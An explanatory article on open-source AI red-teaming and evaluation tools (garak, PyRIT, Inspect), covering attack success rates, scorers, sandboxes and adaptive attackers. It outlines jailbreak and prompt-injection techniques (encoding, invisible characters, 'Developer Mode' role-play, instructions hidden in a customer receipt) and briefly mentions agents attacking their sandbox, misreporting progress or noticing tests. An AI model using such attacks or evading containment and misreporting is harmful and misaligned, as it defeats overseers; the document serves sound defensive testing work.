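# Open-source AI safety testing tools and testing capacity outside the frontier labs

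## What AI safety testing requires and who does it

AI safety testing checks whether an AI system behaves in ways that could cause harm. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, this mostly means sending text to the model and judging its responses. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), have their own testing teams. Since 2023, other people have been able to do a version of the same work with free, open-source tools, including garak (supported by the chipmaker NVIDIA), PyRIT (from Microsoft) and Inspect (from the UK government's AI Security Institute). How much useful testing these tools add is hard to establish, and depends on what a test consists of and what else a tester needs.

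### A test from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a travel insurer has put a chatbot on its website, and its compliance officer worries that a customer could talk it into promising a payout. She first chooses the behaviour to test, namely that the chatbot must never tell a customer that the company will pay a claim. She then writes 40 prompts to try to draw out such a promise, posing as an employee in some and burying the request in a long story in others. The chatbot is her target model, meaning the model or application under test. A generative system can produce different outputs from the same input, as Microsoft pointed out when it released PyRIT, so she sends each prompt five times and collects 200 answers.

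The next component, the scorer, decides whether an answer passes or fails. Hers is rule-based, meaning it looks for set phrases, here "will pay" and "approved". It flags 30 answers, and she records a failure rate of 15%.

Then she reads all 200 answers. Twelve of the 30 flagged answers are refusals that contain a listed phrase ("I can't tell you whether your claim will be approved"). Another six answers promise money in words she had not listed, so the scorer missed them. The corrected count is 24, which lowers the rate from 15% to 12%. Those 24 promises came from ten of her prompts, so she could also report that 25% of the prompts worked at least once. The three percentages differ only because she scored and counted the same chatbot's answers differently.

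### The attack success rate

Testers who play the part of an attacker usually report such a number as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that the scorer counts as successful. An attack succeeds when the target fails, so a high rate is bad news for whoever built the target. For *N* attempts, with prompts *x* and answers *y*:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, y_i)$$

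Here *J* is the scorer, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The rate therefore depends on both the target and the scorer, and changing the scorer can change the rate enormously. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried attacks that translate a request into a less widely spoken language. The ASR was 96.0% when a keyword list did the scoring and 2.7% when a language model did. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, notes that every failed attack a scorer mistakes for a success inflates the rate.

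Researchers also differ over what they count. A common variant, which Nguyen and colleagues write out, takes *n* goals and counts a goal as reached if any of up to *K* tries succeeds:

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{some try } t \le K \text{ has } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works one time in a hundred therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries, even though the attack itself is no stronger. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing mismatched rates to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. They argue that published comparisons of attack success rates often don't support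 the conclusions drawn from them about which system is safer.

### Kinds of test

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "evaluation" to mean any systematic assessment of an AI system, but notes that many people use the word only for benchmarks, which are standard sets of fixed questions. For software tools, the useful definition is a structured, repeatable test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

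Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an attacker would. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It differs from evaluation mainly in purpose. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who know exactly which failure they are looking for can write a benchmark for it fairly easily, and that red-teaming is for finding failures they did not know to look for. In practice the two have become more alike. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red-teaming used to produce descriptions of weaknesses and now increasingly produces attack success rates. Automated tools contribute to this shift because a program can send thousands of attacks and count how many succeed.

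The compliance officer ran a fixed test: she wrote her prompts in advance and didn't change them in response to the chatbot's answers. In an adaptive test, a person or a program changes each attempt based on the last answer. If the chatbot had replied that only the claims department can confirm a payment, an adaptive tester would have posed as the claims department in the next prompt. Fixed tests cost little to run, and two people who run the same one can compare results. But they become less useful over time. Derczynski and colleagues describe how developers learn to handle the prompts in a published set, sometimes because the set has ended up in a model's training data. Scores then rise while the set becomes less representative of what the model will meet in use. Both garak and PyRIT offer adaptive attacks alongside fixed ones.

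All of this has concerned questions and answers. Asking a model hundreds of questions and scoring the replies automatically is a common way to assess it quickly, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. An agentic evaluation instead gives the model tools, such as a command line, and a task that takes many steps, such as breaking into a practice computer network. Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, writes that tests of this kind have historically been slow and complicated to set up; he created Inspect partly [...]

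 to give governments, researchers and companies a common technical foundation, as he puts it in the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The result also depends on the token budget, the limit on how much text the model may read and write during the test. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising such limits changes the capability that testers measure.

### The six parts of testing capacity

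Testing capacity is the ability to carry out informative tests, and a program that sends prompts is only one part of it.

| Part | In the insurer's case | What free software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A program that sends prompts, records answers and applies the scorer | All of it |
| Test content | The 40 prompts and the list of phrases | General collections, with nothing about insurance claims |
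| Skill | Knowing what counts as a promise, and noticing the scorer's mistakes | Defaults and documentation, which lower the entry level |
| Computing money | The fee for 200 answers | Nothing |
| Model access | Permission to send hostile prompts to the chatbot | Connections to many models, without the permission |
| Secure environment | Little, since the chatbot only produces text | Isolation code, without the machines or the people to watch them |

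Free software directly provides testing tools, a good deal of general test content, and the code for a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching real systems. Inspect's companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The AI Security Institute writes that serious evaluators also need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit their calls to model providers, computers to host models, and working methods that connect all of these. It says most teams build all this from scratch.

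A test needs all its parts, so free software helps most when software is the only part missing. A university group with good ideas, a small grant and open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) may benefit a great deal. But an insurer still can't run a test with the software if it has nobody who can tell a binding promise from a polite evasion.

### Who tests, and with what

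Frontier developers have the easiest access to their own models, and some invite outsiders to test them. OpenAI has used external red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Government institutes also test some models before release. The British and American institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Among independent evaluators, the non-profit METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. Academics often work with smaller open-weight models. Nguyen and colleagues, at universities in Germany and Sweden, used three of them and adapted their attacks to the computing resources they had. Mu, who compared six scorers against human judgments, lists no institution. Small developers and firms that deploy somebody else's model, like the insurer, know their own use best but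 have the least reason to publish what they find.

The tools appeared within about a year of one another. The PyPI download page for an early version of garak, *garak, an llm vulnerability scanner*, shows help text dated 8 June 2023. Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024; its red team had begun the project in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts. Inspect followed that spring. The Institute's list of posts dates the open-sourcing to 21 April 2024, but a press release from the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, announced the release on 10 May, and its later posts also give May. Inspect Evals came out in November 2024.

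### Shallow tests and the two claims

A shallow test checks for known failures with fixed prompts and surface scoring, and reveals little about new failures or about a particular use. An outsider can recognise one from its records. The prompts come from a public collection, do not change with the answers, and are unrelated to the target's job. The scorer matches words or patterns, and nobody has checked its verdicts against a human's. The compliance officer's test was fixed and rule-based, but it was not shallow in this sense because she wrote it for her own chatbot and read the answers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls for testing to move beyond static, single-turn automation and cover realistic use over time.

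A shallow test can still be worth running, because the owner learns something if the target fails. How much a pass is worth depends on how common the harm is. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 100 attempts. A run of 300 independent attempts would produce no harmful answers only about 5% of the time, so a clean run is decent evidence against a failure rate that high. If the harm occurs once in 100,000 attempts, the run would be clean 99.7% of the time, and the tester would learn almost nothing from it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out this boundary formally and audits eight test suites against it. She finds that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Her analysis also covers adaptive testing, because any procedure is informative only if it would give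 different results on a safe system and an unsafe one.

The optimistic claim about free tools is that they produce informative tests nobody would otherwise have run. The toolmakers hold some version of this view. NVIDIA writes on its *garak* page of lifting the "LLM security poverty line", and Allaire argues that when organisations each write their own code for the same benchmarks, they duplicate work and run fewer evaluations than they would like. The claim gains support if people who previously had no testing software find failures that the developer missed, or test applications that nobody else examines. Users who merely switched from their own testing code would count against it, unless they used the time saved to run more tests.

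The pessimistic claim is that the tools mostly repeat the same checks. According to its early PyPI page, garak by default runs every attack it has against the target, using the scorer recommended for each. If a hundred firms keep those defaults and build on the same underlying model, they will come close to running one test a hundred times, and any mistake in that test will affect all of them. Records of users keeping the defaults and never checking a scorer would support the claim, while records of users writing their own prompts, correcting the scoring and getting results that differ between applications would count against it.

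Neither download figures nor speed can show which claim is right. We would expect many downloads if either were true. Microsoft reports that PyRIT let its red team generate several thousand prompts and score the answers in hours instead of weeks, but those prompts could be several thousand chances to find something new or several thousand measurements of one known weakness. The consistency that the AI Safety Institute hoped Inspect would bring to testing around the world also fits either claim, because results are comparable only to the extent that people run the same tests. The hardest thing to observe is what a tester would have done without the tool. Each claim could also be right about different tools, users and risks.

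## How Inspect runs an evaluation

Inspect is a Python framework for writing and running evaluations of language models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops it with Meridian Labs, an organisation founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. Users assemble a test from parts that Inspect supplies, or pick a finished test from a collection. Inspect then sends the test to the model, scores the responses and records the results. A scanner such as garak instead comes with a library of known attacks and sends them to whatever model the user names.

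The package is free under the MIT licence and changes fast. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), the download page for the 20 May version, still labels it beta software. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that it had reached version 0.3.287 by 31 October, an advance of 63 version numbers in 164 days. Anyone who hopes to reproduce a result should record which version produced it.

### A question-and-answer test

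Every evaluation in Inspect is a "task" with three parts, as UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation explains. The dataset is a table of samples, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the ideal answer, or guidance for grading). The solver produces an answer to each input. The scorer judges that answer against the target. The insurer's compliance officer could write her chatbot test like this:

```python
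@task
def claim_promises():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("prompts.csv"),
        solver=[system_message("chatbot_instructions.txt"), generate()],
        scorer=model_graded_qa(),
    )
```

Her file has the 40 prompts in one column. The other column holds the same guidance in every row: the reply must not tell the customer that the company will pay a claim. The solver gives the model the chatbot's instructions, sends it the prompt and collects the reply. She then starts the run with one command:

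```bash
inspect eval claim_promises.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna \
  --model-role grader=anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-6 --epochs 5
```

A user can run the same test on another company's model by changing the name after `--model`. Inspect has built-in connections to more than 20 model providers and can also run open-weight models on the user's own machine.

She first has to decide what to test. The command above tests the language model underneath the chatbot, with a copy of the chatbot's instructions, but not the product on the website, which may also have filters, a search function and company documents. To test the product itself, she would have to write an extension that connects Inspect to it. She also has to decide, without help from the software, whether her 40 prompts resemble anything a customer would write.

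A scorer then marks each answer. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* lists about a dozen built-in scorers, most of them rule-based. One checks whether the target text appears anywhere in the answer, another checks only the end of the answer, and others handle multiple-choice letters or mathematical expressions. The simplest, `includes()`, would work roughly like the phrase list in her first attempt and make the same mistakes. It would also reverse her result, because Inspect marks an answer "correct" when the target text is present. A chatbot that said "will pay" in every reply would have an accuracy of 100%.

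A model-based scorer suits her better. Inspect sends the answer and her guidance to a second language model, the grader, asks for a grade of C (correct) or I (incorrect), and extracts the grade from the reply. According to UK AISI's *Model Graded* page, the default instructions are tuned for answers to open-ended questions. That fits UK AISI's teaching example, a test of cybersecurity advice in which the model has to name the right security settings for a web cookie. It may fit a forbidden promise less well, so she might need to rewrite the instructions. She also needs to name a grader, because otherwise the model under test grades its own answers. She could use several graders and take either the most frequent verdict or a strict majority, both of which UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* page offers.

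### Repeats, refusals and missing verdicts

The `--epochs 5` in her command sends each prompt five times instead of the default once, which gives her 200 answers. Another setting, the reducer, combines the five scores for each prompt into one, and it can change the overall result a good deal. In her earlier test, 24 of the 200 answers were promises, and they came from ten prompts. If the grader agrees with her own reading, the default reducer, which takes the mean, reports that the chatbot behaved correctly 88% of the time. Requiring all five answers to a prompt to be safe (`at_least_5`) lowers the figure to 75%. Taking the best of the five scores (`max`) raises it to at least 92.5%, because at most three prompts can have produced a promise every time.

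Keeping the best score from repeated attempts makes sense in a capability test, where the question is whether a model can ever solve a problem. A test of whether a chatbot misbehaves should keep the worst score instead. Inspect offers both options, so users have to remember whether "correct" in their own test means that the model behaved well or that it misbehaved.

Some answers never get a grade. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes a run of four samples in which one answer is right, one is wrong, one crashes the scoring code, and one gets nothing back from the grader that Inspect can read as a grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50% because it counts only the first two. (The example assumes that the user has told Inspect to continue after the crash; by default, the run would stop.) Leaving out the failed gradings is reasonable if the grader fails at random, but it may well fail more often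 on long, evasive answers, which could be the ones most important for the insurer to catch.

The log records how many samples received no verdict, but Inspect counts them after combining the repeats. By default it averages the repeats, so a prompt counts as fully scored even if the grader judged only one of its five answers. To find the missing verdicts, the compliance officer would have to look at the individual repeats.

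Refusals need similar care. If a scorer labels a refusal as "no answer", Inspect converts that label to zero by default, the same value as a wrong answer. In a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a model that refuses therefore gets the same score as one that tries and fails, although only the failed attempt is evidence of inability. In the insurer's test, a refusal is often the reply she wants, so scoring refusals as zero would count some of the chatbot's best replies as failures.

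### The same test with an agent

Now suppose the insurer wants the chatbot to process claims as well as discuss them, using tools that look up a claim and change its status. A claim wrongly marked "approved" in the database is then a bigger worry than a careless sentence. To test for this in Inspect, the compliance officer keeps the task's structure and replaces its parts.

Each sample now includes a prompt and files, in this case a small invented claims database. Inspect creates a separate sandbox for every sample and copies the files into it. The solver becomes an agent, a program that lets the model call tools repeatedly until the model has finished. The scorer then opens the database and checks whether any claim has changed to "approved". She would have to write that scorer herself, but it would measure what the chatbot did, so the polite wording of a refusal couldn't affect the score.

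Inspect's standard agent, `react()`, runs the model in a loop. The model reasons about what to do, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating these steps until it calls the `submit()` tool to give its answer. If the model stops without submitting, the agent sends a message urging it to continue. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* page describes this simple design as the baseline for judging more complex agents and says it can be surprisingly hard to beat by hand-tuning.

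UK AISI's example of an agentic test is a capture-the-flag challenge, a standard exercise in computer security. The model can run shell commands and Python code on a Linux machine, and has to find a hidden string of text called the flag. The scorer is again `includes()`, the crude text matching that scored the insurer's refusals wrongly. It works well here because a model is very unlikely to write the flag by accident, though it doesn't show how the model got it.

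Users running an agentic test must also decide how many attempts the model gets and how long it can work. In the flag example, the model can submit up to three answers, and the conversation can last up to 30 messages. By default, the agent allows one submission. Users can also limit tokens, time and cost, retry refused requests, or have the agent compress a long conversation to fit the model's context window. All of these settings can change the result. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* page notes that a sample that reaches a limit is still scored, nearly always as "incorrect".

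In a test of dangerous capability, a small budget therefore makes the model look less able than it is. In the insurer's test, it would make the model look safer than it is, because a run that ends early leaves the database unchanged and her scorer records a pass. Allowing extra submissions would also bias her test towards a pass. The agent uses the task's own scorer to decide whether the model should try again, so if "correct" means "approved nothing", the model would get another chance after each failure and stop at its first success. She should therefore leave the number of submissions allowed at one.

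UK AISI found that budgets change the result in runs that covered tests from cybersecurity to healthcare. Mistakes in these settings are also easy to miss. According to the version history on UK AISI's *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* page, this ready-made hacking test used each challenge's turn limit as the number of submissions the agent was allowed until 1 May 2026. Both settings are whole numbers, so confusing them need not stop a run.

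### What the sandbox contains

Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it on the model's behalf. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the August 2025 post announcing the sandbox plugins, presents this separation as a security feature, since nothing should happen inside the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. The post adds that an agent might one day try to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox, and that the Institute was working on defences.

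The toolkit has three plugins. Docker Compose, the easiest to start with, runs containers, which are isolated compartments that share the core of the host computer's operating system. The Kubernetes plugin manages containers across larger, more complex environments. The Proxmox plugin is for the riskiest tests and uses virtual machines, each with its own operating system. An accompanying protocol helps testers choose a plugin based on which tools the model may use, how well the host computer is protected from it, and which outside systems it can reach over the network. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* page now lists eight environments, including one called `local` that provides no isolation.

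That page also shows that sandboxing still depends partly on the user. If the compliance officer writes `sandbox="docker"` in her task, the model's shell commands run inside the container, but the code of any tool she has written runs outside it, as part of the evaluation on her own machine. If she adds a tool that emails the customer, a test run could send real emails unless the tool's code explicitly runs that step in the sandbox.

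Users can also give a model internet access by accident. The configuration that Inspect generates for Docker cuts the container off from the network, but a user who supplies her own configuration file replaces the generated one completely. Docker allows outgoing internet traffic by default, so the model is online unless she adds the restriction back. Inspect blocks Docker containers from writing to folders on the host by default, but users are responsible for keeping Docker and the host's operating system patched. UK AISI advises against relying on a restricted user account inside the container, because a capable model may gain full control inside it.

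### Logs and the tools for reading them

Inspect writes a log for every run. For each sample, the log normally contains the prompt, the target, the model's messages, the score and any explanation from the grader. Users can read logs in a browser-based viewer, or use a few lines of Python to turn a folder of them into tables with one row per sample or run. The logs make results much easier to check. If a colleague suspects that the compliance officer's grader was too lenient, he can apply a different scorer to the same 200 answers in her log without querying the chatbot again. The log must include the sample details for this to work, and Inspect can be set to leave them out.

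Agent evaluations can quickly produce more transcripts than people can read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study that used Inspect and the Sandboxing Toolkit to run nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts at each. It produced 6,390 samples, and many of the transcripts were over 10,000 words long. The pass rate leaves out much of this information. UK AISI notes that two agents with similar pass rates can differ in ways that matter for safety, such as how inclined they are to take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. A software bug can also lower the pass rate, which can't be detected from the pass rate alone.

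Inspect Scout, which UK AISI built with Meridian Labs, automates part of the work of reading transcripts. The user writes a question, such as whether the assistant refused to help, and a language model answers it for every transcript. These checks are called scanners, but they only read existing transcripts and don't run attacks. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* page, they can detect refusals, badly configured environments and signs that a model realised it was being tested. Scout also accepts transcripts from several other programs, so evaluators who don't use Inspect can still use Scout.

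A model makes these checks, so they can be wrong in the same ways as a model-based scorer. Scout lets users compare them with hand-labelled examples. A newer open-source tool, Transect, seems to give the human reader a larger role. The AI Security Institute introduced it in October 2026 as a way for evaluators to follow an agent's work, find what deserves a closer look, and check their interpretation against the transcript.

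### What Inspect makes easy and what it leaves open

Inspect's clearest benefit is that it makes evaluations easier to repeat. One configuration file can hold all of a run's settings, and one command can run several tests on several models and resume after an interruption. Exact repetition still takes some care. For example, the publisher of the default Docker image can reuse its name for a newer version, so two runs a few months apart may use different software unless the user specifies the exact image.

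Models are also easier to compare because everyone can use the same task file. However, several settings that control how much a model reasons exist only for certain providers, and the defaults differ, so two models can answer the same questions under rather different conditions.

Testers can also share tests for others to run. Inspect Evals launched with dozens of tests and had more than 200 by June 2026. They cover coding, reasoning, knowledge, behaviour and agentic tasks, though the fact that a test runs does not mean it is a good one.

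Inspect doesn't define safe behaviour, so users have to decide which behaviour to test and whether their test measures it. "Correct" means only that an answer satisfied the target and scorer somebody chose, and Inspect will run a test even if it is badly designed. The compliance officer could use it to run a shallow test with public prompts and a list of refusal phrases, or she could build the database test, read the transcripts and correct her grader. The charge of shallowness, where it is fair, applies to tests like the first one.

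A user who keeps Inspect's defaults gets a weaker evaluation, with one answer per prompt, one submission per agent, and a model that grades itself. The basic solver sends each prompt once and collects the reply, without trying again. A tester who wants an attacker that adapts to the model's replies can write one as a custom solver, but that takes programming skill and some idea of how attackers think.

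### The Engineering Playbook

On 18 June 2026 the AI Security Institute published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to what it has built around Inspect to test frontier models. The Institute said in its announcement that testing such models at scale "needs complex supporting infrastructure" beyond Inspect. The guide divides the work into five layers.

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | The testing framework itself, with reproducible tests that work across model providers and can handle agents |
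| Isolate | Sandboxes, with containment to match the risk of the test |
| Connect | A checkpoint between researchers and model providers, where the organisation can audit calls and control costs |
| Run | The researcher's working platform, including machines, data, computing power and a way to deploy applications |
| Scale | Supercomputer-scale capacity for hosting and studying the largest open-weight models |

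The insurer's question-and-answer test needs only the first of these, and her database test needs the first two. If ten colleagues ran tests on the same company account, she would soon want something like the third, to track each person's spending. The last is for organisations that study very large open-weight models on hardware they control. So the concession matters most for tests that need strong isolation and a lot of computing, such as those for advanced cyber capability, and matters little to someone using Inspect to check a customer-service chatbot.

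Users can adopt the layers one at a time, and the Playbook links to open-source code where it exists. UK AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* says that the Institute designed its Kubernetes plugin around its own systems, and that other organisations may have to adopt some of its conventions or adapt the plugin to theirs. Teams without a Kubernetes cluster can instead use Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, which runs each sample in a sandbox hosted by a cloud service, either Daytona or Modal, while Inspect stays on the tester's own machine. They need an account with the service they choose.

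## How garak and PyRIT automate attacks on a model

Inspect users have to find or write their own attacks, whereas garak comes with a library of known attacks that anyone can run with one command. PyRIT requires much more skill than garak because testers build attacks from the parts it supplies, which include a loop in which one language model repeatedly attacks another.

### The parts of garak

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that security staff use to map a computer network by sending it packets of data and analysing the replies. Similarly, garak sends prompts to a model and analyses its answers, using four main kinds of component.

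A generator connects garak to the target. According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, the generator takes a prompt, returns the output, and handles logins, connections and retries. garak has generators for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Amazon Bedrock and several other services, plus a general-purpose one for web services that return plain text or JSON. The insurer's compliance officer could therefore scan the website's chatbot, including its filters, after writing a short configuration file. She would need permission first, because a scan can affect a live system.

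Each garak probe contains attacks aimed at one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts in a run. Some probes disguise a request, for example by encoding it or adding invisible characters, so that a filter may not recognise it. Others use role-play in which the model's usual rules supposedly don't apply. Prompt injection probes insert text that conflicts with the application's own instructions. garak also has probes for leaked training data, toxic text, malware and false claims. Another probe tests whether code written by the model uses software packages that don't exist. An attacker could register a package under the invented name and put malicious code in it.

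In garak, a scorer is called a detector. Some detectors search for set words or phrases. The one for a well-known family of role-play attacks looks for phrases such as "Developer Mode", which suggest that the model has adopted the role, but it can't detect whether the model then did anything harmful. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that keyword detectors catch only the problem they were written for. The detector for invented packages looks up each name in a public package index. Other detectors are small machine-learning models trained to recognise, for example, toxic language.

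Finally, a buff alters prompts before they reach the target. It might paraphrase them, translate them or put them in lower case. This adds variety to a probe that has only a few prompts.

A controlling program, the harness, connects these components. By default, according to garak's documentation, it reads from each probe which detectors to use. The user doesn't have to choose them, which helps beginners.

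### One scan, from command to percentage

On NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the download page for version 0.15.0, the developers give this command for testing an OpenAI model with encoded prompts:

```bash
python3 -m garak --target_type openai --target_name gpt-5-nano --probes encoding
```

The first two options select the generator and the model, and the third selects a family of probes. garak loads the probes, sends their prompts, passes the answers to the detectors and prints one row of results for each probe-detector pair. It sends each prompt several times. NVIDIA gives the default as ten on that page, but a worked example in the newer documentation uses five, so a careful user would set the number explicitly.

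One row in NVIDIA's example ends in 840/840, which means that all 840 answers seemed acceptable. At ten answers per prompt, they would come from 84 prompts. Suppose the compliance officer runs the same probe and only 714 of the 840 answers are acceptable. garak marks the row as a failure, as it would for even one bad answer, and reports an attack success rate of 126/840, or 15%.

That percentage hides how the 126 successes are spread over the prompts. garak now also reports hit@*k*, an at-least-once rate for *k* attempts at each prompt, averaged over all prompts. garak's *Reporting* takes the method from a standard measure of code-writing ability. For *m* prompts with *n* answers each, where prompt *i* succeeded *c*ᵢ times:

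$$\text{hit@}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the chance that *k* answers drawn at random from the *n* contain no success. Two invented scans with the same 15% success rate show why this matters. In one, 14 prompts each work in nine of ten attempts and the other 70 never work. In the other, 63 prompts each work in two of ten attempts.

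| Scan | Attack success rate (same as hit@1) | hit@5 | hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 strong prompts | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| 63 weak prompts | 15% | 58% | 75% |

The first chatbot has a narrow weakness that its owner could probably find by reading the 14 prompts. The second fails on most of the prompts if the attacker keeps trying. By default, garak reports hit@1 and the value for the full number of answers, which is enough to tell the two cases apart.

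When a row has at least 30 results, garak also adds a 95% confidence interval. The interval accounts for random variation in the sampled answers. It accounts for the detector's mistakes only if garak has figures for how often that detector errs; otherwise it assumes the detector is perfect. That assumption can matter more than the sampling variation. If a detector catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers, an observed failure rate of 15% corresponds to a true rate of about 7%. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* grades detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of failures caught, and rates anything above 0.8 "excellent". A detector with 80% of its flags correct and 85% of failures caught would have an F1 of 0.82 and receive that rating.

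garak saves the scan in three files. One logs every prompt, answer and verdict. Another, the hit log, has only the attempts that succeeded, and a web page summarises the scores. For the compliance officer the hit log is probably the best place to start, since she can read the 126 flagged answers and throw out the false alarms. She would have to open the full log to look for failures the detector missed.

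### What counts as a good score

To help users judge a result, garak compares it with results from a reference group of other models. garak's *Calibration* describes how the developers choose the group: recent models of different sizes, preferably open-weight, with no more than two from any provider. They calculate the average pass rate and its standard deviation for each pairing of probe and detector. The target's result then becomes a Z-score:

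$$Z = \frac{\text{target's pass rate} - \text{average pass rate}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the reference models averaged a 70% pass rate with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the insurer's 85% would give a Z-score of +1. garak's developers describe scores above that level as much better than average. But the chatbot still failed about one time in seven, and its owner may care little that other models are worse. The documentation warns about this case. The web report therefore gives both an absolute and a relative grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each group of tests gets the lowest grade of any test in it, so that a bad failure isn't averaged away.

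These comparisons are hard to reconcile with the original 2024 garak paper, in which Derczynski and colleagues wrote that it would be "pointless" to treat garak results as a benchmark, because each user can configure a run differently and a failure in one setting may be harmless in another. In their view, a model's output counts as a security failure only if it breaks a policy set for that model. For example, decoding a scrambled sentence on request is not a failure unless the sentence or the decoding matters to the chatbot's owner.

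In NVIDIA's example, ChatGPT was far more susceptible to encoded prompts than an older, weaker OpenAI model, which was vulnerable to only two of the encodings. The older model probably couldn't decode most of them. A low attack success rate on this probe can therefore result from either good defences or lack of ability, and the rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

garak's developers are working on this problem. *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a feature that separates the technique of an attack, such as a role-play, from the behaviour the attacker wants, such as hate speech, so that a tester can try one technique against many behaviours. The developers also plan to check first whether the target shows the behaviour when simply asked, because an attack achieves nothing if a plain request works just as well. As of July 2026 they called the feature experimental and incomplete,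 and did not yet have tests for every behaviour on their list.

### Attacks that change with the answers

Most of garak's original probes work through a prepared list of prompts. Such a list covers only a small part of what people might type, so Derczynski and colleagues included an attack generator. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot into toxic replies. The generator uses the target's last answer to write the next prompt.

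The generator drew toxic text from all seven models tested, at rates from 1.0% of answers for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open-weight model. GPT-4's rate was 2.9%, but with at most about 100 answers per model, the gap between it and GPT-3.5 amounts to a couple of answers. The generator learnt from public conversations that developers had already used to make models safer, so many target models had been exposed to its tricks. garak can retrain it on attacks that succeed in later scans. NVIDIA still describes the generator as a prototype, and it still tries to elicit only toxic text.

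In 2026 garak gained a more capable attacker that uses a method called GOAT. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, devised the method because most automated attacks did not resemble how ordinary people use multi-turn conversations. At each turn, an attacking model describes the target's last response, assesses how it bears on the goal, picks a strategy and writes the next message, which is the only part the target receives. The strategies are familiar, such as presenting the request as fiction or hiding it among harmless topics.

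By default, garak's GOAT probe uses a small open-weight Qwen model as the attacker. The probe picks five goals at random from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and gives the attacker up to five turns for each. An internal judge stops the conversation when it classifies the attack as successful, and a separate detector then produces the reported result. The developers advise using different models for the attacker, the target and the detector, because a single model in several roles may miss failures.

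One optional setting in garak can hide successful attacks. A user can run several copies of a conversation at once and tell garak to wait until every copy has ended. If the attack succeeds in three of five copies on the second turn, the internal judge detects this and ends those three, but the detector checks only the last turn and never scores them. The documentation has a warning about this in capitals. The default setting avoids the problem by stopping all copies at the first success.

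The compliance officer could use this probe to run an adaptive test of the failure that worries her. It accepts goals that the user writes, so with little programming she could tell the attacker to extract a promise to pay a claim. She would also have to change the scoring, because the internal judge uses JailbreakBench's instructions, which are meant for harmful content, and the final detector checks for successful jailbreaks (answers in which a model breaks its own safety rules). Neither is likely to detect an over-generous promise about travel insurance.

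Agent Breaker, the other recent addition, attacks agents that have tools. The user describes the agent's purpose and tools in a file, or lets garak ask the agent what tools it has. An attacking model then looks for a weakness in each tool and writes an attack for it. If the attack fails, the model uses the earlier attempts to write a better one and tries it in a new conversation, up to five times per tool. According to garak's documentation, the probe checks for success by talking to the agent. This is a serious limit for the insurer's claims agent, which may report that it has approved a claim when the database is unchanged, or the reverse. The Inspect test in the previous section checked the database directly.

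A default scan includes neither GOAT nor Agent Breaker, because the developers have marked both probes as inactive and garak runs inactive probes only when the user names them. Leaving them out is practical, since both need a second model to run the attack and someone has to pay for or host that model. But it also means that the people who rely most on defaults are least likely to find these adaptive attacks.

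### The parts of PyRIT

Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) describe PyRIT's design in *PyRIT*. Microsoft's red team had already used the tool in more than 100 operations by then. They write that its main parts are "specifically designed for the red teamer persona". PyRIT has six components, and testers can use as many or as few as they need.

*Targets* are the systems that PyRIT sends content to. A target is usually a model, but it can also be something that sends an email or puts text on a web page that a model may later read. The insurer might want this kind of target if its claims agent reads documents from customers, because an attacker could hide instructions in a medical receipt. PyRIT also uses targets to reach the models that help with the attack or score the answers.

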